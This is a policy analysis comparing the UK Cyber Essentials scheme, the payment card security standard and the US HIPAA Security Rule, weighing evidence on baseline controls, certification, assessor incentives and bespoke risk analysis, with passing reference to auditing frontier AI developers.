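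Industry bodies suggested many more controls, but the designers kept to five. They considered whether each control would make a tangible difference against that particular attack, and how much difficulty and expense it would add for applicants. The same test still excludes backups, which are among the most useful things a ransomware victim can have. *Cybersecurity*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), explains that a backup helps an organisation recover but does not keep an attacker out. The scheme's guidance strongly encourages backups but does not require them.

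The scheme has two tiers. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it off and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. In the year to March 2025 the scheme issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates. Only 1.1% of applicants for the basic tier fail, perhaps because most fix their problems before applying or because the questionnaire misses them. A critic quoted in CIR Magazine's *Cyber Essentials at 10* objects that nobody physically verifies the answers in the basic tier. Both certificates last a year but describe the organisation only as it was on the day of issue.

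### Two hundred flaws and four firms

The first evaluation was done on paper, which is why Woods and Seymour left it out of their review. Such and colleagues picked 200 flaws at random from the public register for 2013 and 2014. They also interviewed four small and medium-sized firms, in finance, specialist scientific services, web development and hospitality, and made simplified models of their networks. Two researchers then independently judged whether the five controls would deal with each flaw.

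The later journal article, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports that 137 of the flaws applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate two (1.5%), which no patch could fix. Full and partial mitigation together account for 98.5%, but partial mitigation is a much weaker result. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would remain exposed until a vendor released a patch.

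Even the 69.3% figure assumes that firms install every patch promptly and follow the rules almost perfectly. It also gives every flaw equal weight, although attackers use very few of them. The exercise shows that the list of controls suits its threat model, but it does not measure how often certified firms avoid a breach.

Official documents have overstated the result. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), states that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 flaws. In the 2015 report, that percentage covers only the flaws that applied to the four firms, and it includes partial mitigation. Of all 200 flaws, the controls fully mitigated 131 (about 66%) and partly mitigated 61, for a total of 96%. They did not mitigate the other eight.

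### Forty-five real breaches

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with attacks that had succeeded. A security company gave them 50 confidential incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each breach, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that had to happen for the attack to work, and marked the points where a control could have blocked it.

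They judged that the five controls alone would have been enough in 17 of the 45 cases when they considered the whole first phase of each attack, and in 25 when they considered only the earliest steps of that phase. Nearly all the other cases needed one of the five combined with another measure, most often logging and monitoring or staff training.

The case-by-case results in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* allow a breakdown of the 25 by type of attack.

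| Type of attack | Breaches | Five controls alone enough at the earliest steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 13 | 12 |
| Ransomware | 9 | 7 |
| Running malware | 8 | 5 |
| Phishing | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 25 |

The controls did extremely well against the attack they were designed for and very badly against phishing, where the attacker deceives a person. The numbers are small, and the researchers judged each case in hindsight, which makes it easier to spot a control that would have worked. On the other hand, the sample contains only successful attacks, so it leaves out any that the controls had stopped.

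Patching contributed most often in the study of 200 flaws but least often here, where it was relevant to 19 breaches, compared with 39 each for firewalls and secure configuration. Patching probably ranks differently because the first study sampled software flaws and this one sampled breaches. A patch is the natural remedy for a software flaw, but real intruders also exploit insecure settings and careless people.

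### Where the 92% figure comes from

Ministers rely mainly on a different statistic. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security, because certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim.

The data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, according to the NCSC's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* says this insurance is for UK organisations that certify the whole organisation and have an annual turnover below £20 million. The policy covers up to £25,000, and holders must opt in, according to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*. The 92% therefore describes claims rather than breaches, and the certified organisations it covers seem to be mostly small ones with a small policy.

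The comparison group is less clear. Uncertified firms cannot get the free policy, so they must have obtained cover another way. For an earlier version of the figure, based on 2022 data, the impact evaluation reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with "the same insurance policy". The uncertified firms had presumably paid for it, and a firm that pays for cyber insurance may have more reason to expect an attack than one that receives it free.

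Neither Clark's speech nor the NCSC's brochure gives the number of policies or claims, or the kinds of firm in each group. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) repeats the 92% figure with a footnote citing certificate counts and the scheme's web page.

The figure has also risen quickly. NCSC (2022) put it at 60% for small and medium-sized firms. It was 80% a year later, and IASME, the company that runs the scheme, put it at 92% in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). For every 100 claims made by uncertified firms, the same number of certified firms went from making 40 to making eight. The five controls stayed the same throughout. Annual revisions to the detailed requirements may explain some of the change, but a different comparison group or a very small number of claims seems at least as likely.

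The government cannot check the figure against its own records. According to Narayan (2025) in *Cybercrime*, it knows which organisations have certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident.

### How much of the gap selection could produce

Suppose there are 10,000 insured firms, half careful and half careless. Each year 2% of careful firms and 10% of careless ones make a claim. Suppose also that 40% of careful firms get certified, compared with 5% of careless ones, and that the certificate has no effect.

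The certified group then contains 2,000 careful firms, which make 40 claims, and 250 careless firms, which make 25, for a total of 65 claims from 2,250 firms, or 2.9%. The uncertified group contains 3,000 careful firms, which make 60 claims, and 4,750 careless firms, which make 475, for a total of 535 claims from 7,750 firms, or 6.9%. Certified firms are 58% less likely to claim even though certification had no effect on claims.

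The controls would have to cut the certified firms' claims by 81% to widen that gap to 92%. The table also shows a milder and a more extreme case, again with invented figures.

| Claim rate, careful firms | Claim rate, careless firms | Careful firms that certify | Careless firms that certify | Gap if the certificate does nothing | Real effect needed for a 92% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 20% | 5% | 22% | 90% |
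| 2% | 10% | 40% | 5% | 58% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 1% | 90% | 21% |

In this example, if careless firms claim *k* times as often as careful ones, selection alone cannot push the certified group's rate below 1/*k* of the other group's. Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if *k* were at least 12.5 and the certificate sorted firms almost perfectly. The largest ratio in Marsh McLennan's data was 5.58, between firms with and without automated hardening, so the middle row is more believable than the last.

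So the true effect is probably smaller than 92% but could still be large. The harder problem is that the insurer's two groups may differ in size, sector or reasons for buying cover, and outsiders cannot adjust for that without the underlying data.

### What the government's evaluation measured

The 2024 impact evaluation did not measure attacks, on the grounds that they were too infrequent and victims too reluctant to report them. It surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks.

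Confidence is poor evidence of security. Organisations that had never certified reported understanding and confidence as high as certificate holders did, or nearly so, which the evaluators attributed to overconfidence. The evaluators did not match the two groups in detail, and they reached most certificate holders through the companies that had assessed them.

The survey contains signs that more careful organisations were more likely to certify. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and they rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among non-holders, though certification itself may have raised that concern. The survey also suggests that this selection effect is weaker, since 35% gave government contracts as their main reason for first certifying, and a firm that certifies to win a contract need not be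 unusually careful.

Two survey results bear more directly on the choice between a baseline and bespoke analysis. Among Cyber Essentials holders, 76% reported taking preventive steps beyond the five controls, so there is little sign that the list discourages them from doing more. The survey also included 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. ISO 27001 is an international standard under which an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match. Of these organisations, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, and some may have had good substitutes for the missing controls, but the result suggests that an organisation can complete a formal risk analysis and still lack basic protections.

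### When a company requires it

St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the more than 2,800 independent businesses that sell its services to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the tier with independent testing. Its divisional director of cyber security reports "around 80% reduction" in security incidents and attributes this to the scheme's controls and good practice.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the insurance data, because careful and careless partners alike had to certify. But the NCSC's account gives no incident counts or dates, and there is no similar group of businesses that went without certification over the same period. If the company imposed the rule after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway. The company may also have introduced other security measures at the same time. Still, a mandate across thousands of small businesses is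 closer to the policy question than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else, and a study of those 2,800 firms would be more useful than another year of the insurance figure.

### What the scheme leaves out

The impact evaluation states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks, and it advises organisations facing them to take further measures. Such and colleagues also excluded insiders, attackers with physical access and social engineering (tricking people into giving access) from their tests. The scheme does not cover recovery either, as seen in the argument over backups.

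The government is less careful on its overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, where it claims protection against "almost all cyber threats". That is hard to reconcile with one success in 15 phishing cases. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on the scheme, notes high-profile compromises at UK organisations that were certified at the time. A certified organisation might be breached by an attack that the scheme was not designed to stop, or it might have let a control lapse after the assessment. Only a lapse would be evidence against the way the scheme checks compliance.

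### Who takes it up

Certification is compulsory for some government contracts and otherwise voluntary. By February 2024 just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. That percentage makes uptake look a little worse than it is, because about 95% of UK organisations have fewer than ten staff and many are a single person.

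CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the 46,245 certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026 with the number of businesses that have employees. On that comparison, roughly 52% of employers with at least 250 staff are certified, but 24% of medium-sized businesses, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff. The smallest firms are the least likely to certify, although they have the most to gain from a ready-made list because they are the least likely to have anyone who could analyse their risks.

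More firms have the controls than have the certificate. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses said they followed the rules in all five areas, though nobody had checked. Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI told The Record that the government had offered many incentives but no penalties. He also doubted that making the scheme compulsory for everyone would justify the cost of enforcement. Large buyers can do some of the enforcing by requiring their suppliers to certify, as St. James's Place did, but only 15% of surveyed certificate holders required this.

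Large organisations certify most often, but they also struggle most to meet the list as written. The NCSC has been trialling an alternative route for them, called Pathways, which adds compensating controls to a scheme that began without them. An organisation may use other technical controls if it can show that they give the same resilience to a commodity attack. Small firms need that flexibility less, because they use similar laptops, email and cloud accounts, and criminals who scan the internet for weaknesses attack them all in the same way. A single list suits those firms well and costs a fraction of what thousands of separate risk analyses would. It is less suitable for an organisation that runs unusual systems or has something a skilled attacker particularly wants.

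## The payment card standard: detailed rules checked by certification

Cyber Essentials is short and mostly voluntary, and its basic tier relies on a questionnaire. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is much longer, is compulsory for anyone who handles card numbers, and adds outside inspection. Five card companies (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) set up the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard.

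The standard's twelve requirements cover firewalls, secure settings, stored card data, encryption in transit, malware, secure software, need-to-know access, logins, physical access, logging, regular security testing and company policy. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) counts 79 detailed items under these requirements in version 3.2.1.

The Council writes the standard but does not enforce it. A merchant has to satisfy the bank that collects its card payments, and the bank answers to the card companies. The card companies can fine a merchant or bar it from taking cards, according to *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a 2009 hearing. The record also includes a statement that compliance could cost the largest merchants $18 million a year.

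Merchants that handle more card transactions face closer checks. Those with more than six million a year need an on-site audit by an approved assessor. Those with fewer than a million fill in a questionnaire and buy a quarterly remote scan of their website, so most merchants never have an on-site audit.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) explains why such detailed rules are workable here. Merchants, processors and banks handle similar data in similar systems. A florist and an airline both handle card numbers, and thieves want them for the same reason. This is close to Coglianese and Lazer's condition for prescribing a measure, that firms have similar operations. There is also a weak-link problem, because one careless shop can leak cards issued by many banks.

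### Two ways to depart from the list

Version 4, in force since March 2024, lets firms tailor its requirements in two ways. A firm that cannot meet a requirement because of a genuine technical or business constraint may use a compensating control. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS Compensating Controls vs. the Customized Approach* (2026) explains that the firm must document the constraint and that the control must address the risk behind the original requirement. A firm that could follow the requirement but prefers another method may use the customized approach, provided the method meets the objective the standard states for that requirement.

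Suppose a rule requires antivirus software on every machine. A shop whose old tills cannot run it has a constraint, so it might isolate the tills on their own network as a compensating control. A cloud company that wipes and rebuilds its servers every few hours has no such constraint, but it might argue under the customized approach that malware never survives long enough to do harm.

The cloud company would have a good deal to write down:

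- A controls matrix describes each customized control and how it meets the objective.
- A targeted risk analysis shows that the control protects at least as well as the original requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* sets out both documents.
- Senior management approves the evidence, and the firm repeats the analysis at least every 12 months, according to the text of the rule in WithPCI's *12.3.2 A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement*.

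An assessor then tests the control. Firms that assess themselves cannot use this route, according to Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*. Some requirements also stay fixed for everyone, and McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* cites the ban on keeping sensitive authentication data after the bank has authorised a payment.

The PCI Security Standards Council recommends the customized approach only for organisations that have dedicated risk management and can test their own controls (*PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*). In terms of the break-even example, the Council offers bespoke analysis to firms likely to do it well and has the rest follow the list.

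Most audited firms seem able to meet the requirements as written. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that 25.4% of audited firms used at least one compensating control in 2023, most often for secure software. The highest figure since 2015 was 41.8%, in 2017. These figures come from version 3.2.1, so they don't yet show how many firms will choose the customized approach.

### How long compliance lasts

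The same report has the best available figures on compliance between yearly assessments. Verizon and five other assessment companies pooled results from interim checks, done some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment. The share that still had every control in place was 48.4% in 2015, peaked at 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019, recovered to 43.4% in 2020 and then fell every year to 14.3% in 2023.

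The last figure is very low, but it rests on a small sample. The headline percentages for 2023 match a sample of 63, so 14.3% would be nine organisations. Those for 2022 match a sample of 34, of which 11 were fully compliant. Verizon also suggests that preparing for version 4 took time away from maintaining controls.

Full compliance is also a strict test, since an organisation fails it with a single lapse. In 2023, organisations were missing only 4.5% of controls on average. Verizon counts 29,120 requirements checked that year, or roughly 450 per organisation, so the average organisation was missing about 20. If lapses occurred at random at that rate, almost no organisation would have complied fully. Some did, so the lapses must be concentrated in particular organisations.

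Regular security testing had the lowest rate of full compliance of any requirement in every year from 2014 to 2023. Only 47.6% of firms fully complied with it in 2023, compared with 90.5% for encryption in transit. Testing is a bad requirement to neglect because it is how a firm would notice that its other controls had lapsed.

Verizon and its partners sell assessments, so they gain if customers think compliance needs constant attention. Even so, an annual certificate seems unlikely to describe a firm's security throughout the year when most firms fail a check a few months before renewal.

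### A shop with 35 planted flaws

A lapse matters less if the assessor catches it. To test whether assessors do, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. Under the Council's rules, a shop must fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass. The researchers then bought scans as ordinary customers from four companies on the Council's approved list and two that were not on it.

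Each scanner first examined the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers fixed only what the scanner required, ordered another scan, and repeated this until they had a certificate. They then counted the remaining flaws.

| Scanner | Approved | Price per year | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left on the certified site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
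| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that should have failed. None detected SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them, but that miss is excusable because the flaw is difficult to detect from outside. Other results are much harder to excuse. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the Council's guidance treats as an automatic failure, but only two required a fix.

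The researchers next ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 live shops that took card payments. Of these, 1,031 (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common flaw, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them. Some readers may find that test too strict, but between 43% and 66% of shops would have failed without it, since 520 had two or more disqualifying flaws. On 14% of sites, customers' sensitive information could travel unencrypted.

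The live results are weaker evidence about assessors than the planted flaws are. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that the shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they could not confirm this, and some banks may not read the reports.

The longest version of the questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and a scanner can check the answers to only 31 of them. Researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying on it, although a card company may fine a merchant after a breach.

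### Heartland and the claim that no compliant firm was breached

Defenders of the standard can cite Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017), which states that the company investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and that none of the organisations was fully compliant at the time.

The breach at Heartland Payment Systems, an American processor handling 4.2 billion transactions a year, shows how a certified firm can later be classed as non-compliant. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) records the account of the firm's chief executive, Robert Carr. Intruders got in through SQL injection in late 2007, using a flaw in an old web form. They spent almost six months working their way from the corporate network to the payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed. Approved assessors had certified Heartland several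 times while the flaw was present. Electronic Payments International dates one certificate to April 2008, when the intruders were probably already inside.

Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009. In March, Visa took Heartland off the list of compliant companies "based on compromise event findings", as CU Times' *Visa Pulls Heartland From Security Standard Compliant List* (2009) reports. Visa said the assessor, Trustwave, had failed to notice that Heartland lacked a firewall, used default passwords and did not monitor its network, according to iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks*.

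Visa may well have been right. If so, the certificate was worthless, because faults that basic should have been obvious in April 2008. Visa's findings support the list of rules but discredit the inspection, and merchants choosing a processor could see only the certificate.

Withdrawing compliance afterwards also makes the statistic almost impossible to refute. An investigator who knows that a firm was breached can check hundreds of items and needs only one failure to find the firm non-compliant. Nobody examines firms without a breach in the same way. Suppose compliance gave no protection, and such an investigator would find just 1% of all firms fully compliant on any given day. The chance of finding no compliant firm among 300 victims would be about 5%, or 22% if the share were 0.5%. The same statistic could therefore occur with a very effective standard or, if the investigators are strict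 enough, a useless one.

Comparing individual requirements is a little more informative. Verizon reports that breached organisations had lower compliance on ten of the twelve. Only 8.4% of breached organisations met the logging requirement, according to eWeek. Hindsight affects this figure too, since an investigator who cannot reconstruct an attack is likely to conclude that the logs were inadequate.

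### Which part failed

A breach at a certified firm can mean that the list of requirements was wrong, that the firm did not follow it, or that the assessor failed to notice. The Heartland breach involved all three. The thieves got in through SQL injection, which the standard covered, so Heartland had not followed the list and its assessors had missed the failure. But the thieves then copied data moving inside the company's own systems, while the standard's encryption requirement covers data sent over open, public networks. Carr concluded that the industry needed end-to-end encryption.

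There are other signs that the standard's rules lagged behind. In 2018, criminals used malicious scripts on an airline's website to capture card details from 380,000 transactions, but the standard did not explicitly require businesses to inventory and authorise scripts on payment pages until version 4. At the 2009 hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, complained that American cards still used magnetic stripes. In the UK, chip cards had helped to cut losses on certain transactions by 67% in three years, a reduction that shops could not have achieved through compliance alone.

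Most of the evidence nevertheless suggests that firms did not follow the lists and assessors did not notice. The strongest evidence comes from the planted flaws, because the researchers knew exactly what a scanner should have reported. The balance of evidence may be somewhat misleading, because compliance studies look for departures from the list and rarely for things missing from it.

Replacing the list with bespoke analysis would not fix either problem. A firm that lets a written requirement lapse can neglect its own risk plan just as easily. An assessor who passes an exposed database is unlikely to judge a subtle argument about threats well, and the customized approach already requires assessors to judge such arguments.

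### Assessors paid by the firms they assess

Merchants choose and pay their scanning company. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may earn more, because customers who keep failing can switch to another company. Their experiment does not prove that this is why the scanners passed the shop. Poor technology is enough to explain the flaws the scanners missed, but not why four of them reported an open database and then issued a certificate.

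The Council bars assessors from assessing a control they helped design, which removes one conflict of interest, but the companies being assessed still pay them. It also tests scanning companies before approving them, and told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests to stop companies from gaming them. A company that knows it is being tested can still behave differently with a paying customer. Buying scans unannounced, as the researchers did, would be a better check, and all of their scans together cost $1,198. Banks or card companies could also choose the assessor and recover the fee from the merchant.

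Liability has been a slow alternative. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that two insurers sued Trustwave for malpractice a decade after the breach, over which they had paid out $30 million. MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit* reports Trustwave's reply that the claim was filed too late and that its contract made clear that an assessment guaranteed nothing.

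Paid assessors are probably still better than none. The US Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own security. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multi-factor authentication, and the department now requires independent assessments for many contracts, as Mitch and colleagues recount. But assessors have more incentive to be lenient when they have few clients. A scanning company with thousands of shops as clients can easily do without one of them, whereas an auditor of frontier AI developers would have perhaps a dozen possible clients and could hardly do without any.

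## Health data rules in the United States: every organisation analyses its own risk

The payment card standard gives every merchant the same list of requirements, but US health data rules mostly leave the choice of safeguards to each organisation. The Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a 1996 law, requires every hospital, clinic, pharmacy and health insurer to analyse the risks to the electronic patient data it holds and choose safeguards to match. Since 2013 the rule has also applied directly to "business associates", contractors such as billing companies that handle the data on behalf of these organisations. The rule is probably the largest trial of mandatory bespoke risk analysis in cybersecurity.

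The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003. According to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the department kept the wording as generic as possible so that organisations could comply in different ways. The rule's two central duties are risk analysis and risk management. Risk analysis is an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of patient data. Risk management means adopting measures that reduce those risks to a "reasonable and appropriate" level.

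### Declining a safeguard in writing

The rule also lists specific safeguards, each either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must implement the required ones. For each addressable one, it decides whether the safeguard is reasonable and appropriate, given its size, its technology, the cost and the risk. If so, it adopts the safeguard; otherwise it writes down why not and adopts an equivalent measure where that would be reasonable. Addressable safeguards include encrypting stored data and automatically logging out idle users, which is the health rule's counterpart to NIST's Device Lock.

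Suppose a clinic has a dozen laptops and an old ultrasound machine, all of which store patient data. Laptops are easy to lose and modern ones come with encryption, so the clinic would struggle to justify leaving them unencrypted. The ultrasound machine's software cannot encrypt its disk, and a new machine would cost more than the clinic can afford. The clinic could sensibly use the addressable category here by recording those facts, keeping the machine in a locked room, disconnecting it from the internet and deleting the images each night after copying them to an encrypted server.

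This resembles NIST's tailoring, except that the clinic approves its own reasons. The health regulator normally sees those reasons only if it audits the clinic or investigates a complaint or breach. Cloud Security Alliance's *The HIPAA Security Rule Is About to Change* describes the result as nearly two decades of security programmes that organisations built "to interpret the rule, not to prove it".

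An organisation that accepts that it should encrypt data can still dispute what counts as doing so. HHS fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas after the loss and theft of unencrypted devices, and the centre took the case to a federal appeals court. The rule calls for "a mechanism" to encrypt data, but the court held in 2021 that it does not specify how effective the mechanism must be, and that having employees sign an agreement to encrypt portable devices could count as one. On that reading, a hospital could comply even if every employee signed the agreement and nobody encrypted anything. HHS disagrees with the court's interpretation.

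In a 2021 survey of health care security professionals that HHS cites, only half said their organisation encrypted data in transit everywhere. Among firms audited against the payment card standard, which requires such encryption on public networks, 90.5% fully complied in 2023. The samples are very different, and encrypting data everywhere is a stricter test, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how much the health data rules' flexibility reduces encryption.

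### What auditors found in 104 risk analyses

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 207 organisations by reviewing documents, and it published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). It chose 166 health care providers, insurers and data clearinghouses at random from pools that covered different types and sizes of organisation. It randomly assigned 63 of these to a security audit and 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notification. The other 41 organisations were business associates, whose security it audited.

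Each organisation had ten working days to send its current and earlier risk analyses, its procedures, and evidence that it used and updated them. The auditors then gave a score from 1 to 5:

- 1 meant that the organisation complied.
- 2 meant that it substantially met the criteria.
- 3 meant that it had tried, but inadequately or with some misunderstanding.
- 4 meant negligible effort, such as policies copied from a trade association's template.
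- 5 meant that it gave no evidence of a serious attempt.

Nine of the 63 providers, insurers and clearinghouses (14%) scored 2 for risk analysis, and none scored 1. Seven of the 41 business associates (17%) scored 1 or 2. In total, 16 of the 104 organisations (about 15%) scored 1 or 2, the same total that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) reports. Nineteen organisations scored 5.

Some of the failures were basic. One document sent as evidence described a patient's prescription coverage. Other organisations sent template manuals that nobody appeared to have adapted, or records of a security vendor's work that was not based on a risk analysis. Many had paid outside firms to do the analysis, but those firms often failed to meet the requirements too. Of the 56 organisations that responded to their draft results, 20 said they had misinterpreted the law or the request for documents. But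 organisations can learn, as one small provider did when it went from an inadequate analysis in 2010 to a much better one in 2013 and a comprehensive one in 2015.

Scores for acting on the analysis were even lower, with only four of the 63 and five of the 41 managing their risks adequately. Some had identified risks and done nothing about them, and several had planned encryption but not implemented it within a reasonable time. Coglianese and Lazer had predicted that organisations would neglect both planning and action where enforcement is weak.

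Because the office assigned the 166 organisations at random, it is fair to compare the security scores with the scores for other HIPAA duties.

| Duty | Organisations audited | Share scoring 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Post the privacy notice on the website | 103 | 73% |
| Notify patients of a breach on time | 103 | 71% |
| Put the required content in the privacy notice | 103 | 35% |
| Put the required content in breach letters | 103 | 28% |
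| Analyse security risks | 63 | 14% |
| Give patients access to their records | 103 | 11% |
| Manage security risks | 63 | 6% |

Organisations did best on the two duties that involve a single visible act. They did far worse on risk analysis, but they also did badly on breach letters, even though the rule lists exactly what to include. The table is therefore stronger evidence for short, checkable requirements than for detailed rules in general.

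### The audit result in the break-even example

In the break-even example, bespoke analysis alone did better than a baseline alone only if more than 73% of firms analysed their risks well. At the 15% found in the audits, the average risk is 13.3% under bespoke analysis and 7% under the baseline. The 13.3% figure is too low, because the example assumes that firms that analyse their risks well also act on what they find. At most nine of the 104 organisations can have done both adequately, which raises the average to at least 14%.

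The comparison is rough, partly because the auditors graded documents, and a clinic's paperwork can be better or worse than its security. The example also assumes that a firm with a poor analysis has no protection, but most clinics have at least a firewall and some antivirus software. That assumption would have to be very wrong to change the result, though. For bespoke analysis to match the baseline's 7%, the 85% of organisations with inadequate analyses would need an average risk of about 7.5%, which means they would already be getting about 93% of the baseline's benefit without it.

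The more serious problem is that the example assumes every firm implements the baseline. If only a share *c* of them do, and the rest stay at 15%, the average is 15 − 8*c*, which is below the bespoke average of 13.3% if *c* is more than about 21%. If health organisations followed a security baseline as well as they met the breach notification deadline (71%), the average would be 9.3%. If they followed it only as well as they wrote breach letters (28%), it would be 12.8%, only 0.5 points below the bespoke average.

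The share also depends heavily on who was audited. Of the 150 health care providers, 83 were practitioners and only 25 were hospitals. A company that trains frontier models has far more security expertise than a doctor's practice, so the 15% figure can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would analyse their risks well. The failure to act on known risks is more likely to carry over to AI developers, because it can result from incentives as well as a lack of skill.

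The audits are old, but HHS cites a later inquiry by its advisory committee on health data, which wrote in 2023 that "not much had changed" in compliance.

### An enforcer with fewer investigators

The low scores might result from weak enforcement rather than from bespoke analysis itself. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's watchdog, found in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) that the audits had covered only eight of the 180 items in the office's audit protocol. Two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. None concerned physical or technical safeguards such as locks, logins or encryption, so the auditors could not tell whether a hospital with a bad analysis also had weak safeguards.

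The audits had few consequences. The Office for Civil Rights found serious problems at more than 70 organisations and opened follow-up reviews of three, only one of them about security. It did not require organisations to fix what the auditors found. It then carried out no audits from 2018 until at least mid-2024, citing a lack of money.

The office had 130 investigators in 2010 and 91 in 2023, with a low of 60 in 2022. Over the same period, annual complaints rose from 11,426 to 46,401, or from about 88 per investigator to about 510. These totals include civil rights complaints unrelated to data security. The office must also review every breach that affects at least 500 people, and it received 721 reports of such breaches in 2023.

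The inspector general recommended that the office make sure organisations correct the faults auditors find. The office refused, arguing that the audits were voluntary and meant to give technical help, that forcing corrections could discourage organisations from taking part, and that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of accepting a corrective plan. The inspector general replied that an organisation that pays a penalty still has to comply with the rules. That is true, but an organisation that doubts anyone will check again has little reason to correct its faults quickly.

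Most enforcement follows a data breach. In 2023 the office reached seven settlements over possible violations of the Security Rule, almost half of its total for the year. HHS describes two of them in detail, and in both the organisation may never have done a proper risk analysis. One organisation detected an intruder only after 20 months, when ransomware encrypted its files. The other, a large health system in New York, took two years to discover that an employee had stolen and sold the data of more than 12,000 patients. These cases are weak evidence of how common poor analyses are, because investigators look hardest at organisations that have already had a breach. The random audits are much better evidence.

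Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, including health care, and found more frequent gaps in adoption where checking or enforcement was weak. HIPAA is therefore not conclusive evidence of how bespoke analysis would perform under a well-staffed regulator, but it does suggest that bespoke analysis takes more work to regulate than a baseline. An investigator can check in a few minutes whether a login requires a second factor, but has to understand the organisation to judge whether its risk analysis is thorough.

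### Whether compliance made hospitals safer

Between 2018 and 2023, the number of health data breaches reported to HHS doubled and the number of people affected rose by 950%. Ransomware also spread through other industries in those years, and hospitals had moved most of their records online, so the increases do not show that the Security Rule failed. Comparing hospitals with one another is a better test of the rule.

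In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) used data from 243 hospitals. Compliance may prevent breaches, but a breach can also expose poor compliance, so a simple correlation would mix the two effects. They used simultaneous equations to estimate both effects together, and separated hospitals with mature security operations from the rest.

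Compliance improved actual security in the less mature hospitals but had no effect on it in the mature ones, where a breach reduced compliance. This roughly matches the break-even example, where an added baseline helps only the firms that analyse poorly. But the study measured how compliant hospitals believed they were, and the responses of certificate holders and non-holders in the Cyber Essentials survey showed how unreliable such confidence can be. *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry* (Kwon and Johnson, 2012), an earlier paper, also relied on perceived compliance, at 204 hospitals that reported which of 17 security practices they had adopted.

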